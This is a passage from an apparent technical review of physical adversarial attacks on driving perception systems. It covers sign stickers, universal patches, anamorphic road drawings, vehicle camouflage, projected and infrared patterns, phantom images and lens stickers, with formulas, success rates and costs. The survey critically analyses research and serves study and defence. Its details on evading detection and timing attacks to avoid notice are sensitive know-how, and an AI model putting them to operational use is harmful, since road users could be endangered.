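| 25 m | 30 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 cm |
| 10 m | 75 pixels | 10 pixels | 2 cm |
| 5 m | 150 pixels | 20 pixels | 1 cm |

A pattern with stripes one centimetre wide is therefore just visible at 10 metres but blurs into an even tint at 50. Colour detail has to be coarser still to be visible, because of the sensor's colour mosaic. From 60 degrees to the side, the sign appears half as wide as it does head-on, so its horizontal detail has to be twice as coarse.

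A car approaching a sign at 50 km/h goes from 50 to 10 metres away in about three seconds, and the sign grows fivefold in the image. Fine texture gives the designer of a pattern more freedom but has no effect for most of that time. Large blocks work from farther away but are easier for people to notice.

By the same calculation, the sign in the RP2 tests would span more than 60 pixels in the example camera's image at every lab position, but only about 10 at the start of the drive. Eykholt and colleagues give one success rate for the whole drive, so readers can't tell from it how far away the stickers began to work.

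### One pattern for many scenes or many signs

An RP2 sticker is designed for one kind of sign, but Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, designed a patch to work in any scene. They optimised the patch's average effect over random backgrounds, positions, sizes and rotations, so that it would not depend on its surroundings. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When a printed patch was placed beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

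"Adversarial Patch" attributes the patch's success to the classifier's task, which is to give one label to an image that may contain several things. The patch determines the label by being more prominent to the model than any real object. A picture of an actual toaster of the same size worked much less well. By this reasoning, a detector would draw a box labelled "toaster" around the patch and still find the banana, so a patch beside an object is better suited to an appearing attack than to a hiding attack.

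To fool a model they had not used in the design, Brown and colleagues needed a much larger patch than attackers need to fool a known model on one known image. A printed patch also fooled a phone app to some extent, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Adversarial Universal Stickers*, looked for a sticker that would work at the same position on different traffic signs. They used plain black or white rectangles, which avoid the problem of unprintable colours, and searched for the best position using only the classifier's outputs. The most effective single sticker was a black rectangle measuring 40% by 50% of the sign's size. It made the classifier label a stop sign, a yield sign and a merge sign as pedestrian crossings, with confidence between 65% and 88%.

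On a sign 0.75 metres wide, such a rectangle would still cover about six by seven pixels at 50 metres, so distance would do little to erase it. The rectangle also hides much of the sign, but the results suggest that not just any large obstruction would work. With white rectangles of the same size, average confidence in wrong labels was only 22.9%, compared with 80.2% for black, even though the search chose the best position for each.

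The word "universal" is too strong for a test on three signs. Etim and Szefer used one photograph of each sign and one classifier, and added the stickers digitally. They also chose the stickers' position using the same three photographs on which they reported results, so the experiment provides little evidence about other signs.

### One viewpoint or every viewpoint

Expectation over transformation produces patterns meant to work from many positions. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) instead uses anamorphic drawings, which look like a solid object from one position and like a stretched marking from elsewhere. A drawing of a car lies flat on the road, and from the right position it looks to the camera like an ordinary upright car.

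The geometry is again a matter of similar triangles. Let the camera be at height H, and let the near edge of the drawing be at distance d. To look like an object of height h at that edge, the drawing must extend along the road for

L = d · h ÷ (H − h)

and its far edge must be H ÷ (H − h) times as wide as its near edge. As an invented example, a camera 1.5 metres above the road would see a one-metre-high object eight metres away if the drawing were 16 metres long and three times as wide at the far end. The same drawing looks different from other distances.

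| Distance to the near edge | Apparent height | Apparent width of the top compared with the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.67 m | 1.67 times |
| 8 m | 1.00 m | Equal |
| 4 m | 1.20 m | 0.60 times |

From 20 metres the object looks low and spread out, and from 4 metres it looks tall and narrow. A camera mounted higher or lower would record a different shape at every distance.

Shuvo and Hossain tested the drawings in CARLA, a driving simulator. They selected the drawings with one detector and tested them on four others. The illusion began to work within 10 metres. At seven metres, three of the four detectors reported a car in every frame, while the fourth, RetinaNet, did so only at six. In rain, the average success rate between three and nine metres fell from about 71% to 56%.

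An appearing attack can work at a short range that would defeat most hiding attacks. At 30 to 40 miles per hour, a false car that appears eight metres ahead leaves 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to react, and Shuvo and Hossain argue that the resulting hard braking could cause a rear-end collision. Their drawings probably transferred well because they depend little on the quirks of any one model. A detector that recognises cars should also recognise a faithful picture of one. All the road tests were simulated, so the effects of worn paint, uneven asphalt and real camera processing are unknown.

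Other vehicles' cameras may view a car from any side, and a patch on one door is hidden from most views, so researchers have turned to camouflage that covers the whole body. Most of this work targeted detectors that use a single camera. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attacked models that combine images from six cameras around a vehicle into one overhead map of its surroundings, then use the map to locate other cars in three dimensions.

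The BEVCA method renders the camouflaged car consistently in all six camera views. It also renders the same scene without the car and compares the model's internal maps of the two scenes. The optimiser changes the camouflage to make the maps as similar as possible, so that the place where the car stands resembles empty road. BEVCA compares the maps only around the car's position, because the car takes up about 3% of the map.

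Restricting the comparison to the area around the car proved essential. The researchers scored detection by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds real cars without false alarms. In simulation, the target model scored 0.618 for a normally painted car. It scored 0.612 when the researchers designed the pattern by comparing the whole map, and 0.191 when they compared only the area around the car.

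For a physical test, Lyu and colleagues covered a full-size Audi with the printed camouflage and photographed it from various distances and directions. They counted how many detections of the normally painted car disappeared with the camouflage on, and compared BEVCA with CNCA, an earlier camouflage designed for single-camera detectors.

| Model | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base, used in the design | 30.0% | 49.6% |
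| BEVFormer-small | 29.5% | 47.0% |
| BEVDet-R50 | 42.8% | 64.4% |
| BEVDet-R50-CBGS | 35.0% | 42.1% |

The camouflage worked about as well on models that weren't used to design it as on the one that was. But roughly half of the detections remained, and a following car would have many chances to detect the camouflaged object.

The camouflage at first became less effective with distance, much as the pixel calculation predicts. In simulation, the detector's average precision rose from 0.157 at 10 metres to 0.333 at 25, which Lyu and colleagues attribute partly to the loss of fine detail. It then fell to 0.211 at 40 metres, where the detector performs less well. They give no separate scores for a normally painted car at each distance, so it isn't clear how much of that drop the camouflage caused. Results also varied widely with direction. In one of 24 combinations of distance and direction,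 the detector scored 0.641, slightly better than its average for a normal car.

BEVCA also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, as the glasses attack did. When the penalty was too weak, the camouflage lacked coherent structure and performed poorly, especially at long range. The finished pattern withstood heavy JPEG compression, which had destroyed most of Kurakin and colleagues' finest perturbations. Compression lowered the detector's score further, from 0.191 to 0.113.

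### Cheap to place, hard to take back

Fixed patterns cost little to make. Sharif and colleagues put the cost of printing their glasses at about $0.22. Designing a pattern takes more effort. BEVCA's optimisation ran for about 20 hours on one graphics processor, but the attacker has to run it only once for each design. Brown and colleagues point out that somebody could share a finished patch online for others to print. The pattern also needs no power, and an attacker who puts one on a sign can be far away when a car arrives.

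Fixed patterns on objects save on equipment but can take more labour. *Adversarial camera stickers* notes that the attacker has to modify every object that the model should misread. To make one car miss every stop sign on a route with 30 of them, the attacker has to visit all 30. BEVCA has a similar limit, because a camouflage fits the shape of one vehicle and a different type of vehicle needs a new optimisation.

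The attacker can't choose which cameras see the pattern, either. A sticker meant for one car is also visible to every other passing car, and to drivers, police and maintenance crews. It may fail on the intended target and succeed on a stranger's car. Most published sticker attacks have failed on commercial cars, and an attacker who can't test the target's model may not learn of a failure until the car has passed.

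*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, by Wei and colleagues, describes a trade-off between effectiveness, stealth and robustness to changing conditions. This is clear in fixed patterns, where the large, high-contrast shapes that still work at a distance are also the easiest to see. Disguise helps somewhat, since graffiti on a sign looks like vandalism and a person in odd glasses can plausibly blame the software for a mistake.

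A wearer can take off a pair of glasses and a driver can leave in a camouflaged car, but a sticker on a sign, even a disguised one, remains as evidence until somebody removes it. Investigators can photograph it and test it on the model that failed, and developers can train later models on it or use software that searches images for patches. If an update makes the model immune, the attacker has to design a new pattern and return to the sign to replace the sticker.

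## Changing patterns on objects: projectors, screens and invisible light

An attacker with a projector or a screen can replace or remove the pattern while a car approaches. But the way projected colours look depends on the surface they hit, so an attacker using a projector first has to learn how each colour will look on the target.

### Designing a pattern of light

In *SLAP* (short-lived adversarial perturbations), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected patterns onto a stop sign to make vision models miss it. Earlier attackers could work from a fixed list of printable colours, but a projector has no such list because the effect of its light depends on the surface. Blue light, for example, shows up on the white parts of a stop sign but barely changes the red paint.

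The first step is therefore to sample colours. The researchers photographed the sign without any projection, then under each of 27 plain projected colours. They took the median of ten frames each time to suppress sensor noise, and left a gap after each colour because the camera needed a few frames to settle.

Each recording links three colours: the sign's own, the projected one and the one in the image. In the second step, the researchers trained a small neural network, C, to predict the third from the other two:

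C(surface colour, projected colour) ≈ recorded colour

The researchers estimated that the network's predictions were off by less than 1% per colour channel. Because the network is differentiable, an attacker can calculate how a small change in a projected colour would alter the recorded colour and, in turn, the vision model's output.

The third step is to find the projected image w that minimises

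E[ J( f( b + t(C(s, w)) ) ) ] + λ · ‖C(s, w) − s‖ + TV(w)

Here s is a picture of the unlit sign, and C(s, w) is the predicted picture of the sign with w projected onto it. The transformation t randomly rotates, scales and brightens that picture, and b is a random road scene around it. J is the score that the vision model f gives to "stop sign", and E averages this score over many draws, as in expectation over transformation. The second term, weighted by λ, limits how much the sign's appearance changes. TV(w) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the attack with printed glasses.

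The projection is a grid of 25 by 25 single-colour cells. During the optimisation the sign was between 25 and 90 pixels wide, so a cell was never much narrower than a pixel and the camera could still capture the pattern at a distance.

### How well SLAP worked

Lovisotto and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and the American and German sign classifiers from the RP2 experiments. They sampled the colours with one camera and filmed the stop sign with another, a phone, from 1 to 12 metres away and up to 30 degrees to either side. The success rate is the share of frames in which the model did not report a stop sign.

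The table gives the rates for patterns designed for the model under test. The second column gives the largest factor by which the projector could multiply the brightness of a surface, calculated from the 800 lux of white light it could put on the sign.

| Ambient light | Greatest brightening | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | American classifier | German classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 times | 100% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
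| 300 lux | 3.7 times | 96.5% | 14.0% | 100% | 48.0% |
| 600 lux | 2.3 times | 17.8% | 0.4% | 57.5% | 7.2% |

For the two classifiers, the paper also reports somewhat different rates under the same conditions, such as 69.1% and 12.8% at 600 lux, but the decline is similar. The American classifier sometimes missed the sign even without an attack, so its rates slightly overstate the effect of the projection.

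In dim light, some patterns also worked on models they weren't designed for. A pattern made for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames at 120 lux, but in 32.0% at 300 lux. At 120 lux, patterns made for either detector also hid the sign from Google's commercial vision service in every frame tested. The Google test used only frames from within six metres, because the service missed most of the more distant signs even without an attack.

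The researchers also tested the patterns they had designed indoors by driving a car towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, when the ambient light was about 120 lux. Between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, the attack succeeded in 100% of frames against the classifiers and more than 77% against the detectors. This is good evidence that the colour model carries over from a lecture theatre to a road, at least at the same light level. However, the car was moving slowly, and the projector stood only about two metres from the sign.

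### The limit set by daylight

Until the camera adjusts its exposure, the recorded brightness is roughly proportional to (L + P) × R, where L is the ambient light, P the projected light and R the reflectance, as in the earlier equation for a single pixel. Switching the projector on therefore multiplies the brightness by 1 + P/L, whatever the surface's reflectance. A projector that puts 300 lux on the sign gives the following results.

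| Ambient light | Brightness with the projector on, compared with off |
|---|---|
| 100 lux | 4 times |
| 400 lux, about a clear sunset | 1.75 times |
| 1,000 lux | 1.3 times |
| 10,000 lux | 1.03 times |

At 10,000 lux, the projector makes the sign only 3% brighter. The same ratio limits the contrast within the pattern, because a projector can only add light to a surface. By comparison, if black ink reflects 5% of the light and white ink 90%, a printed pattern has a contrast of 18 to 1 both at noon and at dusk.

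Cameras use a shorter exposure in bright light, which also weakens the attack. In the SLAP tests, the exposure time of the camera that sampled the colours fell from 33 milliseconds at 120 lux to 9 milliseconds at 600 lux, which cut the projector's contribution to the recorded image by almost three quarters.

SLAP failed well before the projection became too faint to see. At 600 lux of ambient light, the projector could still more than double the sign's brightness, yet three of the four models recognised the sign in over 80% of frames. This is probably because brighter ambient light narrows the range of colours the projector can produce on the sign, leaving the optimiser too few to choose from.

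Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that the attack is feasible below about 400 lux, as happens near sunrise or sunset or on dark, overcast days. They put a sunny day at 18,000 lux. To match the ratio of projected to ambient light that worked at 120 lux, a projector would need to put 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times as much as theirs did.

### Why some surfaces resist

The ratio describes overall brightness, but the colour of a surface also limits which patterns are possible. Suppose red paint reflects 80% of red light and 5% of green, the ambient light is 100 units in each colour, and the projector can add at most 300 units to each. The recorded red can then range from 80 to 320 and the green from 5 to 20, so no projection can make this paint look green.

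Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, built such limits into the design of the pattern. Their method, OPAD, predicts the recorded colour g at each pixel as

g = V · M(p) + b

Here p is the colour sent to the projector, M is the projector's distortion of brightness, and b is what the background light adds. V is a three-by-three matrix describing how the projection's red, green and blue mix in the recorded image, and it differs from pixel to pixel because the surface varies. After each step of the optimisation, OPAD computes what the projector would have to show, clips any values outside the projector's range, and predicts the resulting image.

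OPAD also lights the object evenly and designs the pattern as a change from that level, so it can darken some areas by projecting less light there.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried 16 attacks on each of four objects, each aimed at a particular wrong label. All 16 worked on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. Overall, 31 of 64 attacks (48%) worked, but this average depends heavily on the choice of objects. They attribute the differences to optics, because shiny surfaces and colours that already saturate the camera leave little room for change.

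In a test on a book, OPAD, which uses a pixel-by-pixel model, produced the intended label for 10 of 15 targets. An earlier method that applies one colour correction to the whole image did so for 3. The OPAD paper concludes that the attack cannot be made unnoticeable, because the pattern has to be strong enough to overcome losses in the projector and at the surface.

### Screens on a car

A screen mounted on an object produces its own colours, whatever the paint beneath it, and can turn with the object. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) mounted screens on a parked car and tried to hide it from the detector YOLOv2. They designed patches for particular viewing angles, so that the car could show a different patch as the camera moved around it. They filmed from four metres away in an underground car park and counted the frames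 in which YOLOv2 did not detect a car.

Adding a second screen raised success rates considerably. With unchanging patches, the best success rate from behind was 43.4% with one screen and 74% with two. Switching patches had mixed results. For each view, the table gives the best rate among three versions of the optimisation.

| View | No switching | Two sets of patches, switched |
|---|---|---|
| Back of the car | 74% | 81% |
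| Left side | 90% | 12% |

In principle, separate patterns can never do worse than a single one, but an optimiser may not find the best pattern for each view. Hoory and colleagues split 471 training frames between the patches, so each patch was trained on fewer examples, which may explain part of the loss of performance. Three or four patches also did worse than two in views from the back.

Later descriptions overstate what switching patches achieved. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes how the screen changed its patch to suit conditions, then reports that the attack hid the car in about 90% of frames. That figure came from the left side, where the patch never changed. The rate was 80% over a full quarter-circle around the car, using the best arrangement for each part.

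At noon on a sunny day, the attack's success rate fell to at most 23.2%, because the surroundings were brighter and the screens reflected the sun. The patches hid the car from the newer YOLOv3 in at most 13.8% of frames and did not transfer to two detectors with a different design. Some successes were of little use to an attacker, because another vehicle would still avoid a car that its detector labeled "truck". Patches designed to avoid any vehicle label had a success rate of 72%.

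The screen can be separate from the object under attack. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) put a screen on another moving vehicle and used it to make a detector misclassify objects such as traffic signs. This is still an object-level attack because the screen is in the scene, but the attacker no longer needs to reach the sign or shine light on it.

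### Phantoms that last half a second

SLAP, OPAD and the screen patches all use patterns optimised against a model. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) instead showed cars pictures of real things. They define a phantom as a depthless image, projected or displayed, that a driver-assistance system treats as a real object. The approach resembles the anamorphic road drawings in the previous section and probably transfers between models just as easily.

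On a closed road, the researchers projected an image of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla Model X, which braked from 18 to 14 miles per hour. They also embedded an image of a stop sign for half a second in an advertisement on a television screen, which stood in for a digital billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The Mobileye 630, a camera system that alerts the driver, reported fake signs as real when they were shown by a projector or on a screen.

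Accounts differ on how briefly a phantom can appear and still fool the Tesla. The project page gives 125 milliseconds in its headline claim. TechSpot's *Researchers show how hacked billboards could force Tesla's autopilot into a collision* gives 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye and 420 for the Tesla. The longer figure fits the researchers' later account, in which the car detected every phantom sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds.

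The Tesla braked for the pedestrian even though it also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which should have found nothing there. Nassi and colleagues think the car probably follows a "better safe than sorry" policy of reacting to what the camera detects. An attacker could also try to fool the other sensors. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that coordinates a false object in the camera image with false readings in a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

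### Light that people can't see

Drivers and passers-by can see a projected pattern, but they cannot see infrared light, which image sensors also detect. Most cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but manufacturers leave it out of some vehicle cameras to improve night vision. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) attacked these cameras by shining an infrared laser onto traffic signs. Some of the light passes through the sensor's colour filters and appears in the image as a purple, magenta or orange patch.

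A laser beam stays narrow over long distances, so it can concentrate its light on a small part of the sign. In the outdoor tests, the reflection covered only 7% to 17% of the sign. A tenth of the sign receives ten times as much light when the source lights only that area as when it lights the whole sign. Concentrating the light helps the attack work in brighter surroundings, but a laser gives the attacker far less control over the pattern than a projector does. The attacker optimises the size, position and strength of the reflection using only the recognition results and confidence scores of similar models.

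Sato and colleagues tested the attack on four cameras without infrared filters and two kinds of sign-recognition system. Its success rate was 100% indoors with everything still, and at least 80.5% outdoors with the car moving at up to 13 km/h. Any wrong label counted as a success. The laser worked from up to 25 metres from the sign and did not have to follow the car, because the attacker only had to hit the sign.

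The attack's main weakness is that it requires a camera without a good infrared filter, which would block almost all of the attacker's light. Sato and colleagues say manufacturers rarely disclose whether their cameras have one, so nobody outside the industry knows how many cars are vulnerable. To the best of their knowledge, the Tesla Model 3's cameras do not have the filter.

A later attack gives the attacker more control over infrared patterns. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected a pattern from a transparent film, without a laser, and could aim for a particular wrong label. They report higher success rates than earlier work, including in bright light, for less than $50. The attacker can switch the light off, but the pattern on the film is fixed.

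In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used a persistence-of-vision display, in which lights move fast enough to appear as a single picture. The display emits near-infrared light, and a remote signal can change the picture. They report high success rates in tests on two traffic signs and 12 models from up to 20 metres away. They also built a visible-light version that does not require an infrared-sensitive camera.

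### What attackers gain from changing the pattern

An attacker who controls the pattern while the camera runs could switch it off before anyone notices, apply it to only one vehicle, or change it as the camera's view changes. Most of the experiments did not demonstrate any of these uses.

| Study | Switching off to avoid notice | Targeting one vehicle | Changing with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovisotto and colleagues | Possible, not tested | Proposed, not tested | No, one pattern for all views |
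| Gnanasambandam and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | No |
| Hoory and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, but switched by hand |
| Nassi and colleagues | Yes, phantoms of half a second | Not tested | No |
| Sato and colleagues | Less needed, as the light is invisible | Not claimed | No, fixed beam |

Nassi and colleagues made the best use of timing, since their phantom disappeared before a driver had much chance to see it. Brief projection suits appearing attacks because they may need to succeed only for a moment. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) also describes a timed attack, in which a projector adds false lane lines to the road five seconds into a drive and keeps them on for a set period.

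A hiding attack has to last for most of the approach, so people are more likely to notice it, but it may be easier to aim at one car. Suppose two cars approach a stop sign at 50 km/h, two seconds or about 28 metres apart, and each can read the sign from 50 metres. The attacker hides the sign until the first car is 10 metres away, then switches the projector off. The second car is then 38 metres away and has plenty of time to detect the sign. By contrast, a phantom shown to the first car would be equally visible to the second.

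Lovisotto and colleagues say one reason to prefer projectors to stickers is that a projector can target a particular car, but their road test involved only one car. To avoid affecting other cars, an attacker would also have to recognise the target in traffic and switch the projector on at the right moment.

Changing the pattern as the camera's view changes has the weakest support. Hoory and colleagues did the switching themselves while filming, and left a system for locating the camera to future work. Even though they knew exactly where the camera was, switching improved the attack by seven percentage points from one side of the car and removed most of its effect from another. Lovisotto and colleagues suggest a simpler use, preparing patterns for several light levels and showing the one that fits, which would need only a light meter.

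### Power, line of sight and a nearby attacker

Unlike a sticker, a projector needs power and an unobstructed view of the sign for as long as the attack lasts. It also has to be close. With the same lens, doubling the distance spreads the light over four times the area, so 800 lux at two metres becomes 200 lux at four. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that, in ambient light of 120 lux, a projector costing about $3,200, with a longer range than theirs, could light the sign brightly enough from 7.5 metres away, and one costing about $44,000 could do so from 13 metres.

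Sato and colleagues' laser can work from farther away and is harder to notice, but it also needs a line of sight and somebody to install it. A screen on a car needs only a power supply and travels with its target, though everyone nearby can see it.

An attacker who hacked a billboard would not need to be nearby, since the billboard's owner supplies the screen and the power. The attacker would still need an internet-connected billboard in a place where the phantom could do harm. Nassi and colleagues used their own television instead of hacking a billboard, so they demonstrated the car's reaction but not the whole attack.

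An attacker can also avoid visiting the site by tampering with a printed advertisement. *bAdvertisement* (2022) proposes breaking into a printing house's network and hiding a phantom road sign in the advertisement before it goes to print. The attacker cannot control when the sign appears, however, and the poster remains as evidence.

Projected and displayed phantoms leave nothing at the scene, which Nassi and colleagues consider one of the attack's main advantages. But the car's camera captures them, so investigators could still find a phantom if the vehicle saves its video.

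## Fixed changes to the camera's optics: stickers, drops, extra lenses and scratches

An attacker who can reach the camera does not need to alter the road signs, and a fixed change to the optics uses no power and works without anyone nearby. But anything mounted on the lens is out of focus, so the attacker has little control over how it looks in the image.

### Why a small dot becomes a large blur

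Light from a distant point reaches a camera as a beam as wide as the lens opening, and the lens focuses the whole beam onto one pixel. A dot on the lens that is narrower than the opening blocks only part of the beam. The pixel gets darker or takes on some of the dot's colour but still records the scene behind the dot, so an opaque dot looks translucent in the image.

The dot also spreads out. Beams heading for neighbouring pixels overlap almost completely as they pass the sticker, so the dot catches a little of each. If the opening is A wide, and a smaller dot of width s sits a distance z in front of it, then

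width of the blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × (A + s) ÷ z

share of light blocked at the centre = (s ÷ A)²

These formulas give the following values for a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an aperture of 3 mm and a sticker 10 mm in front of it.

| Width of the dot | Width of the blur | Light blocked at the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 500 pixels | 44% |
| 1 mm | 400 pixels | 11% |
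| 0.5 mm | 350 pixels | 3% |
| 0.1 mm | 310 pixels | 0.1% |

On this camera, the blur from any dot is at least 300 pixels wide. *Adversarial camera stickers* reports the same effect in practice. Shrinking a printed dot below a certain size made its blur more transparent but no smaller. With the same focal length, a stop sign 0.75 metres wide spans only 75 pixels at 10 metres, so a single blur would tint the whole sign almost evenly.

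The blur's position depends on where the dot sits on the lens, not on the scene, as long as the scene is much farther away than the sticker.

The attacker therefore needs a universal perturbation, and the best one available is a pattern of a few soft blobs that misleads the model on average over many images.

### Searching for harmful dots

*Adversarial camera stickers* models a dot by mixing its colour γ with the normal value x of each pixel:

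x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · γ

α = α_max · exp( −(d² ÷ r²)^β )

Here d is the pixel's distance from the centre of the blur, r is the blur's radius, α_max is its opacity at the centre, and β sets how sharply it fades. With α_max = 0.3 and β = 1, a dot with a red value of 1 raises a pixel's red value from 0.50 to 0.65 at the centre, to about 0.56 at distance r, and hardly at all at twice that distance. The dot also reduces the contrast of the scene behind it, so two pixels at the centre that would normally differ by 0.20 differ by only 0.14.

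Most values of these parameters describe dots that nobody could make, so the researchers started from real dots. They printed 50 on transparent film, photographed the same scene with and without each one, and adjusted the model until its simulated pictures matched the photographs. This fixed the radius, opacity and fading, so the attacker could choose only each dot's position and one of 10 colours.

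A gradient search easily gets stuck here, so the researchers chose one dot at a time. Their program tried the dot in every colour at each of 45 by 45 positions, kept the best of these 20,250 options and moved to the next dot. It cycled through the dots until the pattern stopped improving, then fine-tuned their positions. Trying every combination of six dots would have taken about 7 × 10²⁵ tests.

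In the physical test, a camera with six-dot stickers on it filmed each object from many angles and distances. ResNet-50, a known classifier, labelled the 1,000 frames of each video.

| Object | Attacker's label | Frames with the attacker's label | Frames with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard | Mouse | 54.8% | 27.1% |
| Keyboard | Space bar | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| Stop sign | Guitar pick | 60.5% | 19.4% |
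| Stop sign | Envelope | 52.5% | 22.2% |
| Coffee mug | Candle | 42.7% | 33.0% |

On average, the attack succeeded in about 52% of frames, but a thousand frames of one keyboard are weak evidence about other keyboards. When the researchers added six simulated dots to many different photographs, the classifier labelled 36% of keyboards as mice and 34% of street signs as guitar picks. The 49.6% in the paper's abstract comes from another digital test, which used 10 dots to make the classifier label keyboards as mice. Adding more dots raises the success rate but makes the dots easier to see.

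The optics greatly limit the attacker. A digital pattern with no physical limits made the classifier label 83% of street signs as projectors, but it needed nearly opaque patches and colours too bright for a printed film.

### Hiding stop signs and sparing other objects

A sticker on a camera lens that hides stop signs from a car may also hide pedestrians, which could reveal the tampering before the car reaches a stop sign. In *The Translucent Patch*, Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020) tried to hide every stop sign from a detector without affecting its other detections. This is harder than fooling a classifier, because a detector scores thousands of possible boxes in each image and the patch has to suppress every one that contains a stop sign.

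Their patch consists of soft-edged ovals, and the optimiser adjusts each oval's position, size, slant and colour. It minimises a weighted sum of four terms:

- the detector's confidence in stop signs
- the overlap between the predicted box and the real sign
- the change in confidence for all other objects
- the distance of the patch's colours from printable ones

The third term is the new one, and it works against the first because the ovals cover everything in that part of the picture.

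Zolfi and colleagues designed the patch for the detector YOLOv5 and tested it on driving footage, both digitally and with a printed patch on a camera facing a screen. The printed patch hid 42.27% of stop signs according to the abstract, but the introduction gives the same figure as a fall in average precision, which is a different measure. Detection of other objects stayed at nearly 80%. The correct answers for these objects were YOLOv5's own detections on the clean images, so the rate without the patch should be close to 100%. The patch therefore seems to have made the detector miss about a fifth of the other objects, although filming a screen may account for some of the loss.

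As a preliminary test, Zolfi and colleagues covered the front camera of a Tesla Model X with plain, unoptimised coloured films. With a red film, the car failed to detect a stop sign, and with a cyan film it displayed a red traffic light as green. The stop-sign result makes sense physically, because a film that passes 90% of red light and 10% of green and blue would make red paint and white lettering both look red, with almost no contrast between them. Zolfi and colleagues gave no success rates for these demonstrations, and a coloured film alters the whole picture.

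*AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) disguises its attack as raindrops on the lens, using a translucent sticker. The simulated drops blur small areas of the image without adding colour. To place them, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which identifies the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's decision, and then searched at random among those parts.

The paper's abstract reports that 20 drops lowered accuracy by more than 45% for one classifier on the ImageNet dataset and more than 40% for another on Caltech-101. Its list of contributions instead gives 61% and 57%, compared with 37% and 40% for an earlier simulated-weather attack that altered the images by a similar amount.

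A printed film may not behave like the simulation, since ink mainly dims or tints light, while a real drop bends it. The film can also pass for rain only for a limited time, because real drops dry or run. An engineer who finds the same drops in the same places on a sunny day has good reason to inspect the lens.

### Extra lenses and false distances

Defocus matters less if the attacker doesn't need to draw a pattern. A second lens in front of the camera can change the apparent size of everything seen through it, and neural networks use size as one cue for estimating distance from a single image. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation*, call this approach LensAttack. A concave lens makes objects look smaller, so they should seem farther away, and a convex lens makes them look larger, so they should seem closer.

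If the added lens has focal length f and sits a distance b in front of the camera, an object at distance D should appear to be at about

D · (1 + b ÷ f) with a concave lens, or D · (1 − b ÷ f) with a convex one

The convex formula holds when b is smaller than f. If b is a tenth of f, a car at 20 metres should appear to be at 22 or 18 metres. Zhou and colleagues use a fuller formula that also includes the camera's focal length. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the depth model, because the formula uses only optics.

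But the models' distance estimates don't depend on size alone. Zhou and colleagues simulated the attack by resizing images, and the table compares their results for the model Monodepth2 with the distance expected from size alone.

| Change to the image | Estimate before | Estimate after | Predicted from size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image cropped to 0.8 and enlarged | 21.1 m | 16.4 m | 16.9 m |
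| Whole image cropped to 0.6 and enlarged | 21.1 m | 14.0 m | 12.6 m |
| Area around the car enlarged 3 times | 24.7 m | 11.4 m | 8.2 m |
| Area around the car shrunk to 0.6 | 14.0 m | 14.8 m | 23.3 m |

Enlarging the whole image worked nearly as predicted, but shrinking only the area around the car hardly changed the estimate. The model probably also uses cues such as where the car meets the road, and these may have outweighed its smaller size.

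In physical tests, Zhou and colleagues report average error rates of 11.48% for concave lenses and 29.84% for convex ones. These rates measure the gap between the estimated distance and the distance the researchers had calculated for the attack, rather than the size of the shift. A low rate therefore means the attack controlled the estimate well. With no added lens, the estimated distance differed from the true distance by about 8% on average, so part of the error comes from the depth model itself.

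The individual measurements are less consistent than the averages. With a car 12 metres from a phone camera, the strongest concave lens raised the estimated distance from 12.67 to 16.73 metres. With a car six metres from a test vehicle's camera, eight of nine arrangements with a concave lens made the car seem closer than with no lens, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the error to blur. Their lens often covered only part of the picture, and the camera couldn't keep the covered and uncovered parts in focus at the same time. Some convex lenses blurred the car so badly that a detector missed it, and the 29.84% average excludes those cases. A longer version of the work, *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, 2024), takes blur into account when choosing the lens.

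LensAttack can degrade models that combine a camera with radar, even though radar measures distance directly. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, simulated the attack against five such models and left the radar data untouched. At the strongest setting, one model's mean depth error rose from 2.04 to 7.74, and a detector's average precision fell from 0.473 to 0.366. The researchers explain that the models rely mainly on the camera's dense image and use the sparse radar points as a supplement.

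### Scratches that turn headlights into streaks

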